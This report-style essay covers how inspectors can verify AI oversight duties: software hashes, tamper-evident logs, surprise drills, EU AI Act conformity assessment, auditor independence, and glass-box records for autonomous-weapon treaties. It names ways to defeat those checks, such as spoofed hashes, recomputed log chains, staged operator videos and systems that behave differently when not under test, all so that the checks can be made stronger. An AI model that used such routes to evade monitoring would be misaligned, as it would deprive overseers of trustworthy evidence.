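A cryptographic hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the whole code, and a sound hash function makes it impractical to create a different file with the same code. The tester records the hash on the day of the test. The inspector recalculates the hash at the hospital in a few minutes and compares the two.

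The hash has to cover everything that affects the rankings. A provider could leave the model untouched but change one line of its standing instructions, such as when to treat chest pain as urgent. The instructions, filters, settings and surrounding code therefore need to be hashed too. Even a harmless security fix will change the code's hash, so the inspector also needs a list of approved versions with the reason for each change.

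Checking the software's hash works well if the software runs on the hospital's own computers. If it runs in the provider's data centre, the hospital sees only what the provider's server reports, and a dishonest provider could send the approved hash while running something else. Some processors can sign a statement of what software they have loaded, which makes this deception much harder. A simpler check is to rerun the software on 200 stored patient records and compare the rankings with those from the test. If the new version ranks 2% of patients differently, there is a 98% chance that at least one of the 200 will reveal it. If it ranks only 0.1% differently, the chance is 18%. The provider must also turn off the model's randomness for the comparison, or the same version may produce different rankings each time.

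Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to expire automatically when the conditions behind them change. This would be easy to enforce if the certificate listed the approved hashes, because a system with any other hash would have no valid certificate.

### Whether the human control works as described

The hospital's logs should show who approved or changed each ranking, and when. To make tampering evident, the software can add to each entry a hash of the entry before it. If someone later alters an entry, its hash will no longer match the one stored in the next entry. Someone who controls the whole log could still recompute all the hashes, so the hospital should send the latest hash to an outside body every day.

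A chain can't reveal that an entry was false when someone made it or that the software never recorded an event. The inspector should therefore pick patients from the admissions desk's records and look for them in the log. If 5% of patients are missing from the log, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Comparing the log with the roster can reveal false entries, such as a nurse's approval of rankings on her day off.

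Drills should come without warning. In 2010, French inspectors found that PIP, a maker of breast implants, had been using unapproved industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, the German certification body that had approved PIP's quality system for years, announced its visits in advance, and staff hid the silicone before the auditors came. European law has since required certification bodies to audit medical-device makers unannounced.

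At the hospital, the inspector could arrive on a busy Monday evening, ask the nurse to overrule a ranking and then to stop the system, and time both. The inspector could also request the hospital's own results from planted errors, if it has any. Poor results on one evening do not prove that the control always fails, but if the nurse doesn't know where the stop control is, the training register is weak evidence of adequate training.

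Incident reports can show whether the arrangement works over a longer period, but a hospital can hide incidents by not reporting them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. A single patient sent home by mistake will rarely attract that kind of attention. The inspector can compare the hospital's reports with death records, complaints and insurance claims, which other people keep. An incident repository for weapons, like the one in Senator Kelly's bill, would need similar outside sources, such as reports from aid agencies.

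### What rests on documents

The AI Act checklist by Buscemi and colleagues, mentioned earlier, contains 66 checks. Each is either a test, which measures how the system behaves, or a control, which examines a process, a document or a design feature.

| Part of the checklist | Tests | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | 0 | 7 |
| Robustness and safety | 5 | 2 |
| Privacy, transparency, fairness and social effects | 6 | 19 |
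| Accountability, quality, risk, documentation and records | 2 | 25 |
| Total | 13 | 53 |

None of the seven checks on human oversight is labeled a test. This is partly a choice of label, because one check confirms that an operator can take control at any time, and an inspector could test that by asking an operator to do so. But nothing in the checklist measures how many of the system's errors the operator catches.

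A check can also be weaker than its label implies. Buscemi and colleagues class red-teaming as a test, but they describe it as examining whether adversarial testing takes place, which an assessor could do by reading a report. When they applied the checklist to software that detects cyberattacks on Scania's vehicles, the entry for manual override described engineers and operators overriding the software's decisions and relabelling data during development, so an inspector would still want to see someone override a decision in a working truck.

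Documents are still useful for checking paperwork duties, such as naming the person responsible for an update. They also give the inspector specific claims to check. If a provider has written that "a nurse reviews every ranking within two minutes", the inspector can look in the log for rankings that no nurse reviewed in time.

### Who assesses whom under the AI Act

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which in many cases it carries out itself. *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, describes how the provider verifies its quality management system, examines its technical documentation, and checks that its development process matches that documentation.

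Who does the assessment depends on the type of system.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Triage software covered only by Annex III | The provider |
| Biometric systems, with harmonised standards fully applied | The provider, or an outside body if the provider prefers |
| Biometric systems, without those standards | An outside body |
| Triage software that is also a medical device needing outside review | An outside body, under medical-device law |

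The outside bodies are "notified bodies", organisations that a government has approved for the work. According to the 2024 text that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, if police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a system that needs this kind of assessment, a public authority does the assessment instead of a notified body. The Digital Omnibus has since amended the article, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, so a provider should check the current wording.

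These rules give the triage provider an incentive to describe its product as a tool that sorts patients without assessing them clinically, because it may then be able to certify the product itself. If it admits that the software infers urgency from symptoms, it will probably need a notified body. The danger to a misranked patient is the same either way, so there is reason to be sceptical of the provider's account of what its software does.

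A notified body's review also relies largely on documents. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, which applies to biometric systems, the notified body examines the quality system and the technical documentation, then continues to monitor the quality system. It can require more tests, and it must carry out its own if the provider's don't satisfy it. But it may examine the trained model only after other reasonable means have failed. Casper and colleagues would presumably want that access near the start of the review.

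Harmonised standards are meant to set out what the law's general wording requires of providers in practice. Authorities presume that a provider who follows one meets the matching legal requirement. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this presumption takes effect only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

The standards are late. The European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, records that the Commission asked for them in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard in July, though the briefing dates its publication to October. That standard covers quality management for AI providers in every sector. The briefing lists the others as still in development.

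A quality management standard can require the triage provider to have a procedure for testing, but it doesn't specify how many hostile letters to send or how many misses are too many. The standards still in development would have to set those numbers, so the people who write them will settle questions that legislators left open. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) therefore has some practical importance, because it asks the Commission to make sure that the organisations drafting the standards work more openly.

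### Who does the checking, and who pays

Demand for evaluators is growing quickly, but the supply is small. California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators of leading models depend on AI companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. An evaluator who publishes a harsh report may not get access to the company's next model.

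In 2023 the EU gave makers of older medical devices several more years to meet its new rules, largely because there were too few notified bodies to assess the devices in time. A shortage of assessors could also delay AI rules, since the Digital Omnibus already postponed duties partly because national authorities were not ready.

The other problem is that notified bodies charge the companies they assess, as financial auditors do. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron as a warning about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients, and Boeing's 737 MAX as a warning about letting a company certify too much of its own work.

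There is good experimental evidence that who pays auditors affects what they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes an experiment run with environmental regulators in Gujarat, India. Factories there had chosen and paid their own pollution auditors, who regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

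AI auditing is harder than measuring smoke. The researchers also made several changes at once, so nobody knows how much each contributed. Still, a regulator could copy the arrangement fairly easily by charging providers a levy and assigning the auditors itself. Brundage and colleagues also recommend accrediting auditors, requiring them to disclose financial ties, and setting up a body to audit them.

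The Pentagon's own testing office avoids the problem of private clients, but its testers depend on the department they judge. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to cut its staff by about half, to roughly 45 people. The proposed two-thirds budget cut reported by the Arms Control Association would come as the Senate committee's draft gives the office new duties.

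Suppose an office of 45 people worked in teams of five, and each review of a weapon's software took four weeks. The office could complete 117 reviews a year if it did nothing else. Reviewing every weekly update to three types of drone would require 156. Automation could cover some of the gap by rerunning old tests, but someone still has to judge the failures and travel to the range. If Congress adds the duties without restoring the staff, the office will probably have to rely more on evidence from the programmes seeking approval for their weapons.

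### Verification between states

The Pentagon can at least order its own units to open their computers to inspectors, but a government that signs a treaty on autonomous weapons cannot order a rival to do the same and must still find out whether the rival is complying.

Older arms control relied on objects that are hard to change. Under New START, which expired in February 2026, American and Russian inspectors could visit each other's bases and count the warheads on a missile. But a drone that needs an operator's approval may look just like one that doesn't. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, the physicists Gubrud and Altmann (2013) conceded that converting one into the other could be as simple as flipping a software switch. They considered it virtually impossible to verify that software has no autonomous option, and thought states would find the attempt far too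 intrusive.

They proposed checking individual attacks afterwards instead. They wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who wanted a treaty requiring a human decision for each use of force. Their design works like this:

1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, the commands, and preferably a video of the operator's hands. Operator and commander each hold a physical key that identifies them and unlocks the weapon.
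2. When the operator orders an attack, a sealed device on the console calculates a hash of the record and stores it with the time. Gubrud and Altmann call it a "glass box", because everyone may know its design.
3. The console sends the hash and time to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately records when the weapon fires.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation periodically collect the hashes. The state keeps the records themselves, and the hashes alone reveal nothing about its tactics.
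5. If an attack looks suspicious, the organisation asks the state for the record. An altered record will not match its hash, and the operator's command must have come before the shot.

Suppose a drone destroys a bus and the victims' government suspects that the drone chose its own target. The accused state could produce the sealed record to show that an officer selected the bus at 14:02:10 and the drone fired at 14:02:19. If the state had no record, or one that didn't match, the suspicion would be much stronger.

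The hash proves only that nobody changed the record after the console sealed it. A state could have software press the button and store a staged video. An officer who approved 100 targets in a minute would also leave 100 valid records. Comparing the times on those records would expose the officer, but the treaty would need a rule about how long a decision should take. Undeclared weapons would have no glass box.

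Secrecy is a serious objection, since a full record could reveal how well a weapon's sensors work. Gubrud and Altmann would let the state disclose only selected details, but a single hash can be checked only against the complete record. Their sketch therefore needs an addition: the console would have to hash the video, the command and the operator's identity separately, which is a standard technique.

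War has also changed since 2013. Many attack drones now destroy themselves along with anything attached to them, so inspectors would usually have only the box on the console. Jamming can stop the two boxes from communicating. If a box cost $50 and the drone $500, an army that buys a million drones a year would spend $50 million a year on boxes. That is affordable, but it gives commanders another reason to object.

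Critics also argue that a state could obey for years and then send new software to its whole fleet overnight. Gubrud and Altmann, in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, reply that attack records, routine inspections and national intelligence together would reveal any violation large enough to matter strategically. They also argued in 2013 that an effective autonomous weapon would need large tests that are hard to hide. That argument seems weaker today, because developers can do much of the work in simulators, and a drone that legally finishes an attack on a chosen target already uses much of the software needed to choose one.

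Later researchers have mostly worked on verifying how states develop and run very large AI models. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed that AI chips save occasional snapshots of the model they are training, so inspectors can check a developer's account of the training. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check compliance, including features built into chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. They note that much of the technology doesn't exist yet or has not faced serious attempts to defeat it. Their methods are for systems that use thousands of advanced chips, whereas a drone can choose a target with one cheap chip.

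For weapons, it may be more practical to limit physical features that software can't change. A drone with a 20-minute battery can't search a province for a day, and a gun bolted to a ship can't follow people into a village. Inspectors can verify both in an afternoon. These limits would restrict the harm if a state broke its promise about the software, though they would not guarantee a human decision.

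A treaty can have value even when verification is weak. Gubrud and Altmann point out that states have largely respected the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers without any inspection system. But armies had little to gain from those weapons, whereas Ukraine's experience suggests they have a good deal to gain from autonomy.

### What an inspector can verify now

The costs below are rough estimates for the invented hospital. They assume that an expert needs ten minutes for each record or attack.

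| Duty | Can an inspector verify it now? | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| The software on the hospital's computers is the approved version | Yes | A few minutes |
| The provider's remote server runs the approved version | Partly | 200 replayed cases, or special hardware |
| The provider reported its attacks honestly | Largely, if it registered the test in advance | 17 hours to rerun and judge 100 attacks |
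| The log is reasonably complete | Yes | 10 hours for 60 patients |
| The nurse can overrule and stop the system | Yes, for the shift inspected | One evening and extra staff |
| The system misses fewer than 0.1% of ordinary critical patients | Yes, with pooled hospital records | 1,050 hours for 6,300 patients |
| No attacker could fool the system | No | – |
| The system behaves the same when nothing marks a test | Only roughly, by comparison with live use | About 16 weeks of silent running |
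| A commander used "appropriate" judgement | No, unless the rule defines it | – |
| Another state's drones have no autonomous mode | No | – |

The version check, the rerun, the log sample and the evening drill together take one person about a week, so a regulator could reasonably require them every year. The large statistical test takes far more work, but hospitals using the same version could share it.

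One of the unverifiable duties is that a commander exercise appropriate judgement, which no inspector can measure. If the rule instead required the commander to see an image less than an hour old and spend at least two minutes on each target, an inspector could check both from a sealed log. A commander could still look at the image for two minutes without thinking, so the army would also need exercises with planted targets.
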